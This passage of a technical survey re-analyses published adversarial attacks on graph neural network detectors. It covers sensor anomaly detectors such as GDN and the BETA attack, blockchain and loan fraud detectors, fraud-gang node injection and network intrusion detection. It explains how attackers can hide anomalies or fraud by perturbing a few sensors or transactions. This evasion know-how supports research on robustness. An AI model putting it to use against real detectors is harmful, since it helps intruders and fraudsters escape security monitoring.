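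$$z_i=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{j\in\mathcal N(i)\cup\{i\}}\alpha_{ij}Wx_j\Big).$$

Removing attention would stop false readings from changing the weights but would reduce accuracy. When Deng and Hooi gave all neighbours equal weight, F1 fell from 0.81 to 0.68 on SWaT and from 0.57 to 0.48 on WADI.

To make the forecast, GDN multiplies each $z_i$ by $v_i$, entry by entry, and passes the results for all sensors through ordinary neural network layers, which output one predicted reading per sensor. In Deng and Hooi's formula, these layers receive all the representations at once, so a sensor outside the target's neighbourhood can also influence the target's forecast.

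The anomaly score of sensor $i$ is its standardised forecasting error,

$$a_i=\frac{|s_i-\hat s_i|-\mathrm{median}_i}{\mathrm{IQR}_i},$$

where $s_i$ is the real reading, $\hat s_i$ is the forecast, and IQR is the interquartile range of the sensor's errors. GDN compares the largest score, after smoothing, with a fixed threshold.

Standardising the errors makes the most predictable sensors the easiest to disturb. If a sensor's errors have a median and an IQR of 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the threshold is 26.4, an attacker can cause a false alarm by shifting an accurate forecast by 0.055. With an IQR of 0.02, the shift would have to be about 0.53. An attacker can also hide an anomaly by moving the forecast closer to the faulty reading. If a reading from the first sensor is 0.08 away from its forecast, its score is 39. Moving the forecast 0.03 closer lowers the score to 24, which is too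 low to trigger an alarm.

Liu, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Multivariate Time-Series Anomaly Detection based on Enhancing Graph Attention Networks*, extended GDN to a model called TopoGDN. It has two additions:

- Before attention, filters that span two, three, five and seven time steps pick out short and longer patterns in each sensor's readings, and the model averages their outputs.
- After attention, the model adds nodes and edges to the graph in stages and records when connected groups and loops appear and disappear. This technique is called persistent homology. The model adds the resulting numbers to the sensors' representations.

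The forecast, the standardised error and the fixed threshold work as they do in GDN. Liu, Hao and colleagues designed the additions to improve accuracy, not robustness.

### Direct attacks on all sensors

The first tests of such detectors against FGSM and PGD changed every sensor's readings directly. In *Towards an Awareness of Time Series Anomaly Detection Models' Adversarial Vulnerability*, Tariq, Le and Woo (2022) attacked three detectors, allowing each reading to change by up to 0.1 standard deviations. Only one of the three, MTAD-GAT, is a GNN. It applies attention across sensors and, separately, across time steps, and combines a forecasting error with a reconstruction error.

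The table gives MTAD-GAT's F1 on data from a Mars rover (MSL), a soil-moisture satellite (SMAP) and a set of computer servers (SMD). In the surrogate attack, the attacker did not have MTAD-GAT's parameters and used a simpler GNN to compute the changes.

| Dataset | No attack | FGSM | PGD | PGD through a surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSL | 0.950 | 0.719 | 0.687 | 0.727 |
| SMAP | 0.894 | 0.804 | 0.775 | 0.815 |
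| SMD | 0.999 | 0.803 | 0.665 | 0.749 |

The surrogate attack did 66 to 85 per cent as much damage as PGD with full access, so keeping the parameters secret gave little protection.

Tariq and colleagues state in their abstract that performance fell to as low as 0 per cent, but none of their results for anomaly detectors is that low. The lowest F1 is 0.49, for MSCRED, an autoencoder tested on synthetic data. They also report that MSCRED flagged every point as an anomaly when attacked, which is inconsistent with an F1 of 0.49. Only 1.1 per cent of the points are anomalies, so flagging every point would give an F1 of about 0.02. The figures for MTAD-GAT do not have this inconsistency.

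The third detector, CLMPPCA, monitored a satellite for the Korea Aerospace Research Institute. PGD raised its forecasting errors up to 42-fold, and the detector then flagged everything as anomalous. The system's developers reproduced the attack on the deployed version and took that version offline.

These attacks mostly caused false alarms because they were untargeted and increased the models' errors, which raises anomaly scores. An intruder who wants to stay hidden needs to reduce the errors, which may be harder because the attack has to bring the forecast close to one particular value instead of moving it away in any direction.

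### BETA: leaving the target alone

An operator might respond by securing the most important sensor. Xaviar and Ardakanian (2025), in *Budgeted Adversarial Attack against Graph-Based Anomaly Detection in Sensor Networks*, tested what an attacker could still do. Their attack, BETA, leaves the target's readings unchanged and alters those of at most five other sensors, each reading by no more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

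BETA allows larger changes than the earlier tests did, but at far fewer sensors. A reading between 0 and 1 has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so the earlier limit of 0.1 standard deviations is at most 0.05 on BETA's scale and often much less.

The attacker knows the learned graph and can query the detector, but does not have its parameters or architecture. BETA works in four stages:

1. It trains a surrogate model on the detector's answers about the target.
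2. An explainer called GAFExplainer finds the part of the graph that best reproduces the surrogate's decision. The sensors in that part become candidates.
3. If there are too many candidates, BETA keeps the five with the highest eigenvector centrality, a measure that ranks a node highly if its neighbours also rank highly.
4. PGD changes the readings of these five sensors in the direction that makes the surrogate wrong about the target.

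BETA can both hide anomalies and cause false alarms, because PGD pushes the prediction away from the true label, whether that label is normal or anomalous. The attacker has to see the other sensors' readings before sending false ones from the compromised sensors. Xaviar and Ardakanian assume that sensors send their data in batches at different times, and that the attacker intercepts the other batches while delaying those of the compromised sensors. The attacker does not know the model, but this is still a strong assumption about access to the network.

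BETA was tested on SWaT, WADI and SJVAir, the last of which is a network of 41 air-quality sensors in Fresno, California. The anomalies in SWaT and WADI come from staged attacks on the plants, while those in SJVAir are synthetic bursts of random noise. In the table, "area" means the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), and the random attack disturbs five sensors chosen at random.

| Detector and dataset | F1: no attack | F1: random | F1: BETA | Area: no attack | Area: random | Area: BETA |
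|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDN, SJVAir | 0.98 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| GDN, SWaT | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| GDN, WADI | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| TopoGDN, SJVAir | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| TopoGDN, SWaT | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| TopoGDN, WADI | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.62 |

Xaviar and Ardakanian report average F1 falls of 50.45 per cent for GDN and 36.07 per cent for TopoGDN, but these are percentage points. In relative terms, GDN lost 72 per cent of its F1 on SJVAir. They give 39.16 per cent in the conclusion as the largest fall in F1, but this is GDN's average fall in the share of decisions about the target that stay correct.

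TopoGDN's clear average advantage over GDN in robustness comes almost entirely from SJVAir, where TopoGDN lost 29 points and GDN lost 70. On SWaT, TopoGDN lost 44 points and GDN lost 48, and on WADI TopoGDN lost slightly more than GDN. The results vary too much across the three datasets to show that filters over time or persistent homology protect a detector.

The starting scores for GDN are also higher than in the original tests. Deng and Hooi reported an F1 of 0.81 on SWaT and 0.57 on WADI, while Xaviar and Ardakanian report 0.85 and 0.79 before the attack. They score each sensor separately rather than each time step as a whole, which may explain the gap. Under attack, GDN still reached 0.45 on WADI, not far below Deng and Hooi's 0.57 without an attack.

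PGD starts from a random point within the limit and takes ten steps of 0.01, so a reading that starts 0.1 below its true value can only get back to that value, even if the most damaging value is 0.1 above it. A longer attack could do more damage. The printed formula for each step multiplies all the readings by a mask that is zero for every sensor except the chosen five. Taken literally, this would set the other sensors' readings to zero, including the protected target's. The mask is presumably meant to apply only to the changes, as the threat model requires. If the code followed the formula as printed, the results would greatly overstate what five small changes can do.

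What counts as a small change also depends on the device. In SWaT, 26 of the 51 nodes are actuators, and devices such as valves usually report a few fixed states. A simple check would catch a valve reading of 0.1 where only 0 and 1 occur.

### How much the choice of sensors matters

Xaviar and Ardakanian credit most of BETA's success to its choice of sensors. To separate this from the effect of how the attack changes the readings, they also ran PGD without the explainer. They ran Nettack, the greedy attack, restricted to changing readings, both with its own choice of sensors and with the explainer's. Averaged over both detectors and all three datasets, adding the explainer lowered F1 by a further 11 points with either attack, while replacing Nettack with PGD lowered it by about 5 points. These averages support their conclusion, but for GDN on SWaT, replacing Nettack with PGD lowered F1 nearly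 as much as adding the explainer to Nettack did (13 points versus 14).

Those comparisons leave out the attack on randomly chosen sensors, which caused GDN's largest fall after BETA's. The F1 loss it caused was 88 per cent of BETA's on SJVAir, 58 per cent on SWaT and 74 per cent on WADI. The random attack is not bound by the limit of 0.1, though. It replaces each reading with a random value from the sensor's whole range, which changes the reading by at least 0.25 on average. The result therefore shows that GDN copes badly with broken neighbours, but not that small changes at random sensors would do as much damage. The tests don't include a random attack limited to 0.1, so they leave that question open. TopoGDN coped much better with the random replacements, losing 6 to 10 points.

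An attack limited to a few sensors can be almost as effective as one with no limit. On SJVAir, GDN was right about the target in 86 per cent of cases without an attack. Changing one well-chosen sensor reduced this to 50 per cent, and changing six reduced it to 25 per cent, close to the 23 per cent that BETA reached with no limit on the number of sensors. GDN was more resistant on WADI, where changing one sensor lowered the share only from 90 to 88 per cent and changing six lowered it to 62 per cent. If GDN simply averaged over many neighbours, one sensor could not have had such a large effect on SJVAir, so the attention weights or the layers after them must give some sensors far more influence than others.

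The explainer also strengthened the attack in a direct comparison on SJVAir. GDN remained correct in 37 per cent of cases when six sensors were chosen by centrality alone, compared with 20 per cent when the explainer chose the candidates. The choice of centrality measure mattered much less. Eigenvector centrality always did best, but sometimes by less than half a percentage point, while BETA's own result with six sensors differs by 5 points between two of the experiments.

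Xaviar and Ardakanian conclude that safeguarding the target is "entirely ineffective" if correlated sensors remain open to attack. That claim is too strong. Their tests show that protecting the target is not enough, but they did not attack the target directly for comparison, so they cannot show that protecting it is useless. They leave testing defences to future work.

### The same attacks in a smart home

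In a master's thesis, *Adversarial Vulnerability Assessment of GNN-Based Anomaly Detection in Smart Home Environments*, Hadji (2026) ran both kinds of attack on the same detectors. The data come from 32 devices in a real house, including motion sensors, smart plugs and a kettle. The detectors, GDN and MTAD-GAT, learned the owner's routine from about three weeks of data. The anomaly was a stranger who used the house for about two days. Both detectors flagged 79 per cent of the stranger's time steps at a threshold that also flagged 10 per cent of normal ones.

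The attacks tried to hide the stranger by lowering the forecasting error. The largest allowed change was 0.02 on readings scaled from 0 to 1, a fifth of BETA's limit.

| Attack, with changes up to 0.02 | Devices changed | GDN: still detected (%) | MTAD-GAT: still detected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 79.0 | 79.0 |
| FGSM | all 32 | 62.1 | 63.8 |
| PGD | all 32 | 55.4 | 58.9 |
| Indirect attack modelled on BETA | 3 | 67.5 | 62.1 |
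| Indirect attack modelled on BETA | 5 | 63.6 | 60.2 |

For GDN, attacking five devices produced about two thirds of the reduction in detection that PGD achieved with all 32. For MTAD-GAT, it produced more than nine tenths. Protecting the target and limiting the attacker to five devices therefore helped GDN somewhat and MTAD-GAT very little. An attacker who could query the model's scores but not see its parameters did less well. With changes of up to 0.005, this attack reduced detection to about 73 per cent for GDN and 74 per cent for MTAD-GAT, similar to FGSM at the same limit.

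Hadji's indirect attack resembles BETA but uses no explainer. For GDN it chooses devices by their centrality in the learned graph, and for MTAD-GAT it also uses the attention weights. Hadji suggests that these weights reveal MTAD-GAT's weak points, which would explain why MTAD-GAT held up better than GDN against PGD but worse against the indirect attack. That is plausible, but the two models differ by only 3.4 to 3.5 percentage points under PGD and under the indirect attack at five devices, and the results come from one house, one target device and one training run per model. Hadji also describes the target in one place as the device with the highest anomaly score and in another as chosen at random. The choice matters because the alarm depends on the largest error over all devices, while the indirect attack lowers the error at only one.

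The attacks could also change readings in ways a real intruder could not. Each forecast uses the last 30 readings, one per second, so a single reading appears in up to 30 overlapping windows. Hadji attacked each window separately, so the same reading could take a different false value in each. BETA's formulas also compute a separate change for each window. A compromised sensor sends only one value at a time, so a real attacker would have to find a single sequence of false readings that works for all the windows at once, and this would probably reduce detection less.

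### Why a fixed threshold adds to the damage

GDN takes its threshold from the largest error on clean validation data. In Xaviar and Ardakanian's tests, the threshold is 22 to 27 times the interquartile range (IQR) for GDN and 15 to 21 times the IQR for TopoGDN. The threshold stays fixed when an attack shifts the overall level of the scores, so a detector can fail even if most anomalies still score higher than most normal readings.

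The random attack on GDN looks like such a failure. On SJVAir, F1 fell from 0.98 to 0.37, but the area under the precision-recall curve fell only from 0.83 to 0.72. An area of 0.72 guarantees an F1 of at least 0.57 at some threshold, because the area would be smaller if F1 stayed below 0.57 at every threshold. On SWaT, the area of 0.87 guarantees an F1 of at least 0.72 at some threshold, while the fixed threshold gave 0.57. The guaranteed improvement is smaller under BETA, where the area of 0.44 on SJVAir guarantees an F1 of only 0.34, compared with the measured 0.28.

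This reading is tentative because the figures for SJVAir are inconsistent. A detector with an F1 of 0.98 must have an area under the curve of at least 0.86, even if all its false alarms have the highest scores, but the table gives 0.83 before any attack. The two measures must therefore come from different decisions or scores, and the same may be true of the results under attack.

GDN must have missed some anomalies under the attack, because its F1 was below 0.40. A quarter of the SJVAir test data are anomalous, so a detector that flagged every anomaly would have an F1 of at least 0.40, even if it also flagged every normal reading. The attack therefore cannot simply have pushed all the scores above the threshold. One possible cause of the missed anomalies is the standardisation. GDN's formula does not specify the period over which to take the median and IQR. If that period includes the attack,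 larger errors on normal readings increase the IQR, which shrinks the standardised scores of real anomalies. Taking both values from clean data, as Hadji did, prevents this.

In Hadji's tests without an attack, tightening the threshold to cut false alarms from 10 to 1 per cent of normal time steps reduced detection from 79 to 59 per cent for GDN and from 79 to 37 per cent for MTAD-GAT. For MTAD-GAT, that drop is about twice the one caused by the strongest attack. Hadji measured the attacks only at the 10 per cent rate, so it is unclear how much the detectors would still detect under attack at a false-alarm rate that a household might accept.

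An operator could reset the threshold when scores start to drift, but this only works if anomalies still stand out. Tariq and colleagues found that MSCRED's scores under attack followed much the same pattern as in normal periods, and concluded that adjusting the threshold would not help much. An attacker could also manipulate a threshold that adapts to recent scores, since false readings that slowly raise the normal level of error would raise the threshold too.

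## Attacks on fraud detectors under the limits of real transactions

A fraudster can change an account's average payment only by making more payments, which costs money and changes other features too, whereas an attacker who controls a sensor can make it report almost any value.

### What one payment changes

Suppose an account has made four payments worth 8 ether (Ethereum's currency) in total, a mean of 2. One more payment of 0.5 ether lowers the mean to 1.7, but also raises the count to 5 and the total to 8.5. The more payments the account has already made, the less an extra one shifts the mean, just as an added neighbour shifts an average less when there are already many neighbours.

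The side effects can cancel most of the gain. Suppose a detector's score is the mean plus 0.2 times the count plus 0.1 times the total. Editing the mean alone would lower the score by 0.3, but the real payment lowers it by only 0.05, because the higher count adds 0.2 and the higher total adds 0.05. If the detector instead treated busy accounts as safer, the higher count would help the attacker.

An $L_\infty$ budget lets every feature rise or fall by up to the same amount. On a blockchain, nobody can delete a past payment, so counts and totals can only rise. The mean can fall, but on a busy account with 1,000 payments and a mean of 2, one more payment of 0.5 lowers it by only 0.0015. Even on an account with four payments and the same mean, halving the mean takes eight more payments of 0.5, which triples the count. *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime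 Analysis* tests an attack that reroutes payments instead. If only the recipient changes, the sender's count and total stay the same, but those of the old and new recipients change.

### Valid records and the features a fraudster controls

In *FraudBench*, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) measured how much such limits matter for models that use features but no graph. They attacked a small neural network with a variant of PGD that could change each standardised feature by up to 0.1. They handled impossible records in three ways: discarding them after the attack, repairing them after every step, and repairing them while also freezing the features that a fraudster does not control.

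In loan data from the lender Lending Club, for example, the monthly instalment follows from the loan amount $P$, the monthly interest rate $r$ and the number of months $t$:

$$\text{instalment}=\frac{P\,r(1+r)^t}{(1+r)^t-1}.$$

Plain PGD changes all four numbers independently, so they no longer satisfy the equation. The repair recomputes the instalment from the other three. In the card data, PGD can produce a card that is partly Visa and partly Mastercard, and the repair sets it to one type.

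The table gives the AUPRC and the number of valid successes, meaning changed predictions on records that satisfy all the rules. The counts are averages over three runs.

| Dataset | AUPRC: no attack | AUPRC: plain PGD | AUPRC: repair and freezing | Valid successes: discarding | Valid successes: repair | Valid successes: repair and freezing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club (loan defaults) | 0.308 | 0.105 | 0.105 | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
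| IEEE-CIS (online card fraud) | 0.433 | 0.075 | 0.412 | 0.0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Sparkov (simulated card fraud) | 0.626 | 0.005 | 0.501 | 0.0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

On the loan data, discarding invalid records makes the model look almost immune, but an attack that repairs them as it goes finds hundreds of times as many valid successes. Freezing features as well produced more valid successes, but the total number of changed predictions was nearly the same. With repair alone, 73 per cent of the successes were valid, which implies about 2,830 changed predictions in all. The repair enforced only the instalment formula, so the other successes probably broke different rules, such as the one that a borrower cannot have more open accounts than accounts in total. Freezing the credit records prevents such violations.

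The loan model was weak before any attack. Its AUPRC was 0.308, and random scores would give about 0.2 because a fifth of the borrowers default.

On the online card data, freezing removed nearly all the valid successes and kept the AUPRC close to its value without an attack. Zeng and colleagues attribute the contrast to how much the features that predict fraud overlap with those a fraudster can change. Borrowers report their own income and loan purpose, but card fraudsters cannot edit a payment company's internal risk features. A large fall in accuracy under plain PGD is therefore weak evidence of real evasion unless the fraudster can change the important features.

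Adversarial training, which trains the model on attacked records, raised the AUPRC under the restricted attack from 0.105 to 0.316 on the loan data, from 0.412 to 0.453 on the online card data and from 0.501 to 0.577 on the simulated data. Clipping unusually large or small values before prediction did not help on the loan data and made results worse on the other two datasets. An attack that moves each feature by at most 0.1 standard deviations rarely produces values extreme enough to clip.

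### Evading Ethereum detectors with two or three transactions

The inputs to a GNN fraud detector on a payment network come from transactions between accounts, so repairing a single record is not enough. An attacker may know which feature changes would lower a score but still has to find transactions that produce them, which Frankart and colleagues call the inverse feature-mapping problem. Their attack constructs valid transactions, guided by the GNN's gradients, so it cannot use feature combinations that no real activity would produce.

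They tested seven architectures on ETHFRAUD-30K, their Ethereum dataset. The attack evaded GATv2 78.4 per cent of the time, while GraphSAGE resisted 85.2 per cent of attacks and also detected fraud well, with an F1 of 0.905. If the other 14.8 per cent succeeded, the attack evaded GATv2 about five times as often as GraphSAGE.

Two or three payments hardly change the averages of a busy account. The accounts that evaded GATv2 may have had short histories or scores near the threshold, or the payments may have worked mainly by adding neighbours. The right defence depends on the explanation. For example, a minimum account age would help with short histories but would not stop an established account from adding a neighbour.

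The attack also covers fraud rings, in which one flagged account can expose the others. If three accounts independently escape detection with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the whole ring escapes with a probability of 0.24. Raising the lowest probability by 0.1 increases this to 0.32, while raising one of the others by 0.1 increases it only to 0.27. Frankart and colleagues weight their attack's objective by probability and find that this directs effort to the accounts most likely to be detected.

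Adversarial training helped architectures that learn how to weight neighbours, with "up to 53.6% improvement", but made models that sample neighbours less robust. The improvement could be in percentage points or relative to the starting value. If it applied to GATv2, the attack's success rate would fall from 78.4 per cent to 24.8 per cent with a gain of 53.6 points, to 36.4 per cent with a relative cut of 53.6 per cent, or to about 67 per cent with a relative gain in resistance. On any of these readings, the attack would still evade the defended GATv2 more often than the undefended GraphSAGE, so choosing GraphSAGE would have protected the detector more than adversarially training GATv2.

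Attacks designed for one architecture transferred poorly to others, which suggests that an attacker who has to guess the architecture would do worse than the main figures indicate. Frankart and colleagues see this as a reason to combine several models in an ensemble. However, in tests of feature-only models on the online card data, Zeng and colleagues' ensemble of three model types had an AUPRC of 0.030 under attack, compared with 0.412 for the neural network alone. An ensemble that averages its models' outputs can fail if one model makes a confident mistake, so low transferability alone does not make an ensemble safe.

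### The dispute over attention

Frankart and colleagues conclude that sampling neighbours gives more stable decisions than attention. A plausible explanation is that when a new payment adds a neighbour to the fraudulent account, averaging dilutes that neighbour's influence and sampling may leave it out, while attention can give it a large weight.

But GraphSAGE also differs from GATv2 in that it usually averages the neighbours it samples and applies separate weights to the node's own features. To find out whether the sampling, the averaging or the separate weights matter, someone would have to attack versions of GraphSAGE that each lack one of them. The fraud detectors that Liu and colleagues verified also average over neighbours and have separate weights for the node itself, yet a different username length was often enough to change their decisions. Liu and colleagues did not test attention,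 so their results do not contradict the ranking on Ethereum, but they show that averaging does not guarantee robustness.

Papalamprou and Terzis (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about attention in *Graph neural networks for credit default prediction*. When they used FGSM and PGD to change borrowers' features, a GAT kept a larger share of its predictive power than GraphSAGE did. Adversarial training made the models more stable without reducing their accuracy on unaltered data.

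A difference between the graphs could explain the disagreement. Papalamprou and Terzis link each borrower to the $k$ others with the most similar financial and demographic features. If all the neighbours resemble each other, moving attention from one to another hardly changes the weighted average. On Ethereum, a fraudulent account may have paid an exchange, a victim and an accomplice, whose features are very different, so a shift in attention can change the score much more. In the earlier attention formula, the second sum is small for the borrowers and can be large for the Ethereum accounts.

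PGD changes a borrower's features directly, including demographic ones that a real applicant may be unable to change, while Frankart and colleagues' attack can act only through transactions. PGD also normally keeps the graph fixed, which is unrealistic when the graph is built from the features, because a borrower who reports a different income should get different neighbours. With a fixed graph, the altered borrower keeps neighbours who resemble the original borrower. Those neighbours would tend to pull the prediction back towards the original one, and attention could strengthen this effect by giving them more weight than the altered borrower.

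The two studies also use different measures, attack success rate and how well the detector ranks accounts under attack. Suppose a detector gives all fraudulent accounts a score of 0.60 and all honest ones at most 0.30, with a threshold of 0.50. An attack that lowers the fraudulent scores to 0.45 succeeds every time, yet the detector still ranks every fraudulent account above every honest one. A GAT could therefore have both the higher attack success rate and the better ranking under attack. Attention seems to be a weakness when an attacker can add neighbours that differ from the existing ones, but there is much less reason to expect that weakness in a graph where neighbours are nearly identical.

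### Fraud gangs that add their own nodes

In the attacks described so far, the fraudster acts through an account or loan application already in the detector's data. *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks* (Choi, Kim and Whang, 2025) studies gangs that add new nodes, such as fake reviews posted under several names. Its attack, MonTi, chooses the new nodes' features and edges together, so it combines a feature attack with a structural one. It leaves the existing nodes' features unchanged.

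MonTi trains on a surrogate model and generates all the new nodes at once. The number of new nodes is about 5 per cent of the number of nodes in the gang and its immediate neighbourhood for the fake-news and spam-review data, and about 20 per cent for the insurance data. Every gang gets at least one new node, with a cap on the number for very large gangs.

Choi and colleagues tested three general GNNs and three designed for fraud. Two of the fraud-specific GNNs, CARE-GNN and PC-GNN, learn which neighbours to sample, to make it harder for fraudsters to hide among honest neighbours. The third, GAGA, aggregates neighbours in groups. The table shows the share of the gangs' fraudulent nodes that each detector missed before and after the attack.

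| Detector | Surrogate | Fake news: missed (%) | Spam reviews: missed (%) | Insurance claims: missed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | GCN | 46.7 → 92.6 | 87.1 → 92.2 | 27.7 → 99.5 |
| GraphSAGE | GraphSAGE | 26.0 → 97.1 | 43.8 → 65.3 | 13.7 → 61.0 |
| GAT | GAT | 11.3 → 94.3 | 35.1 → 93.3 | 16.8 → 100.0 |
| CARE-GNN | CARE-GNN | 48.0 → 90.2 | 29.8 → 31.9 | 16.4 → 26.8 |
| CARE-GNN | GCN | 48.0 → 88.4 | 29.8 → 55.6 | 16.4 → 18.6 |
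| PC-GNN | PC-GNN | 55.6 → 90.1 | 59.1 → 69.9 | 16.2 → 20.6 |
| PC-GNN | GCN | 55.6 → 89.4 | 59.1 → 94.2 | 16.2 → 19.8 |
| GAGA | GAGA | 21.7 → 46.9 | 28.0 → 37.7 | 15.7 → 35.0 |
| GAGA | GCN | 21.7 → 41.3 | 28.0 → 29.6 | 15.7 → 27.3 |

Choi and colleagues conclude that the fraud-specific detectors are more robust than the general ones. This holds for GAGA, and for all three fraud-specific detectors on the insurance data. It does not hold for PC-GNN on spam reviews, where the attack raised the share of fraud the detector missed from 59 to 94 per cent.

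Against CARE-GNN and PC-GNN on spam reviews, MonTi did much better with a plain GCN as the surrogate than with the detector's own architecture. Knowing the architecture should not weaken an attack, so the likely reason is that these detectors' learned selection of neighbours makes them hard to optimise against. If so, the low figures in the rows with matching surrogates reflect a failed search rather than a robust detector. The GCN surrogate's success also shows that attacks can transfer well between architectures, although those on Ethereum did not.

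MonTi's results mostly support the case against attention. Comparing only how much fraud each detector missed after the attack is misleading, because the GAT missed less than GraphSAGE before it on two of the three datasets. Assuming that fraud missed before the attack stayed hidden, MonTi hid 90 per cent of the spam reviews that the GAT had caught and 38 per cent of those that GraphSAGE had caught. The corresponding figures were 100 and 55 per cent for insurance claims, but 94 and 96 per cent for fake news. GraphSAGE's robustness on Ethereum therefore does not carry over to every graph or to attackers with a larger budget.

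Choi and colleagues tested how much the new nodes' features contribute to the attack by replacing them with features copied from random nodes in the fake-news data, while keeping MonTi's method for choosing the edges. CARE-GNN then missed 78.2 per cent of the fraud, compared with 88.8 per cent under the full attack in the same experiment and 48.0 per cent with no attack. The attack with copied features therefore produced about three quarters of the full attack's increase in missed fraud. For GAGA, copied features raised the share missed from 21.7 to 25.7 per cent, while the full attack raised it to 43.7 per cent. Defending GAGA against carefully chosen features would remove most of the attack's effect, but the same defence would help CARE-GNN much less.

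The results with copied features are also a more realistic estimate of what a gang could achieve on this dataset, because those features belong to real articles. The features MonTi generates may not correspond to anything a gang could post. For continuous features, MonTi keeps each number between the lowest and highest value in the data but does not check whether the combination is possible. Each article in the fake-news data has 768 features, which presumably encode its text, so a gang would have to write an article that produced the chosen numbers. This is the inverse feature-mapping problem again, and MonTi does not solve it. Even with copied features, the gang would still need to create the chosen connections.

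After the attack, larger gangs were much harder to catch. With a GCN surrogate, the attack raised the share that CARE-GNN missed from 48.0 to 58.7 per cent for gangs with at most ten nodes in the gang and its neighbourhood, and from 55.0 to 98.7 per cent for those with more than 1,000. Choi and colleagues take this as evidence that large gangs are dangerous. But the budget grows with the size of the neighbourhood, and the smallest gangs could add only one node. A test with the same number of new nodes for every gang would show whether size itself matters. Choi and colleagues suggest defences that look for suspicious groups among a node's neighbours, but do not test them.

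### Why robustness tests need a feature-only baseline

When an attack on a GNN succeeds, the weakness may lie in message passing or in the features. Testing the same transactions on a model without message passing would help tell which. If they evade both models equally often, a more robust way of aggregating neighbours is unlikely to help much. The comparison is useful even without an attack, because the simpler model may detect more fraud.

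In Maganti's retest on the Elliptic Bitcoin data, for example, GraphSAGE reached an F1 of 0.689, the GAT 0.610 and the GCN 0.503, all well below the random forest's 0.821. XGBoost, another tree-based method, reached 0.775. An ordinary neural network with the same features reached only 0.549, below GraphSAGE and the GAT, so the tree models' advantage came from using these particular features better rather than from the features alone. Maganti also used F1 on the test period to decide when to stop training the neural networks, which should have favoured them over the random forest.

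The random forest's input also depends on the graph, because 71 of each transaction's 165 features summarise its immediate neighbours. An attacker can therefore change that input by changing a neighbour. A stricter baseline would use only the other 94 features, although some of those also have problems, as explained below.

Maganti makes the stronger claim that the real connections are harmful, because randomly shuffling the edges raised GraphSAGE's F1 from 0.290 to 0.380, and removing all edges raised it to 0.316. But 0.290 is far below the 0.689 that GraphSAGE reached in the main test, and close to the 0.294 it scored when training included the connections of the test period. The shuffling result may therefore describe a poorly trained GraphSAGE, and it does not show that connections harm the model that scored 0.689.

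A random forest might also respond differently to small changes. A decision tree's output changes only when a feature crosses one of its cut-offs, so many small changes have no effect, but a tiny change to a value near a cut-off can send the record down a different branch. Zeng and colleagues attacked XGBoost with a method that needs only the model's outputs. On the online card data, XGBoost's AUPRC fell to 0.037, compared with 0.109 for the neural network under the same attack. But only 3 per cent of the records that the attack produced for XGBoost were valid. After Zeng and colleagues discarded the invalid records, XGBoost's AUPRC was 0.548, higher than the neural network's 0.432.

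The second ranking is weak evidence about robustness because the neural network's AUPRC without an attack was 0.433, so discarding invalid records essentially restored its ordinary performance. Zeng and colleagues report results for the attack with repairs on the neural network and the ensemble but not on XGBoost alone, so their results don't show how well tree models resist valid attacks.

Papalamprou and Terzis did include feature-only baselines, and their tuned and adversarially trained GNNs outperformed logistic regression, a random forest and gradient-boosted trees. This is somewhat surprising, since a graph built from borrowers' features adds no information to them. The graph may have helped by letting the GNNs average over similar borrowers. Some of the difference may also come from the tuning and adversarial training, which a fair comparison would need to match in the baselines.

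Even the random forest's lead on Elliptic is uncertain. In *Revisiting Elliptic++ for Bitcoin Forensics*, Liang, Trimborn and van Giersbergen (2026) examined an extension of the dataset that labels addresses instead of transactions. Its features summarise each address's whole history, including payments made after the moment of prediction. When Liang and colleagues recomputed the features using only earlier payments and split the data by time, the random forest's F1 fell from 0.846 to 0.291, and it no longer outperformed logistic regression.

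They also point out that the original Elliptic features, which Maganti used, contain information from the test period. Keeping later connections out of training does not remove this information. Their figure of 0.291 is for addresses, so it cannot be used to estimate how far Maganti's 0.821 would fall with clean features. But the gap between the random forest and the GNNs could shrink or disappear with such features.

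The same leak could distort a test of evasion. A fraudster's extra payments can help only if they happen before the detector scores the account. If the features cover the account's whole history, they also include payments made after that point, and the attack looks more effective than it would be in practice.

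## Why some intrusion detectors withstand feature changes

An intruder on a computer network can disguise malicious traffic by padding packets with junk data or pausing between them. In tests from 2021 and 2024, changes like these defeated detectors that looked at each connection separately but had almost no effect on GNNs. The usual explanation is that a GNN also uses the pattern of connections, which padding and pauses don't change. *Defending Network Intrusion Detection Systems Based on Graph Neural Networks* (Galli, Venturi and colleagues, 2026) still describes GNN detectors as relatively robust to feature attacks for this reason. But the early tests used weak attacks, and results with stronger ones are mixed.

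### From network flows to a graph

Monitoring software condenses network traffic into flows. Each flow records one exchange between two endpoints, with features such as duration and the number of packets and bytes. An endpoint is often an IP address and a port, a number that identifies a program or connection on the machine at that address.

In a flow graph, the endpoints are nodes and each flow is an edge with its own features, so finding malicious flows means classifying edges. In a line graph, each flow is a node, and an edge joins two flows that share an endpoint. Ordinary GNNs for classifying nodes work on a line graph unmodified, but the graph can become very large, since a thousand flows at one endpoint produce 499,500 edges.

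Lo, Layeghy and colleagues (2021), in *E-GraphSAGE*, adapted GraphSAGE to flow graphs. Their endpoints have no features, so every node starts with the same vector of ones. The model classifies a flow between $u$ and $v$ in three steps:

1. At each endpoint, average the features of all $n_v$ flows there, which gives $\bar e_v$.
2. Compute $h_v^{(k)}=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W^{(k)}[h_v^{(k-1)}\oplus\bar e_v]\big)$ for two layers, with $\oplus$ as in GDN.
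3. Join the results for $u$ and $v$, and convert them into probabilities that the flow is benign or malicious.

In the algorithm Lo and colleagues published, a flow's score depends only on flows that share one of its endpoints, although they describe the model as using a two-hop neighbourhood. The algorithm doesn't update the flow features between layers, so the second layer averages the same numbers again.

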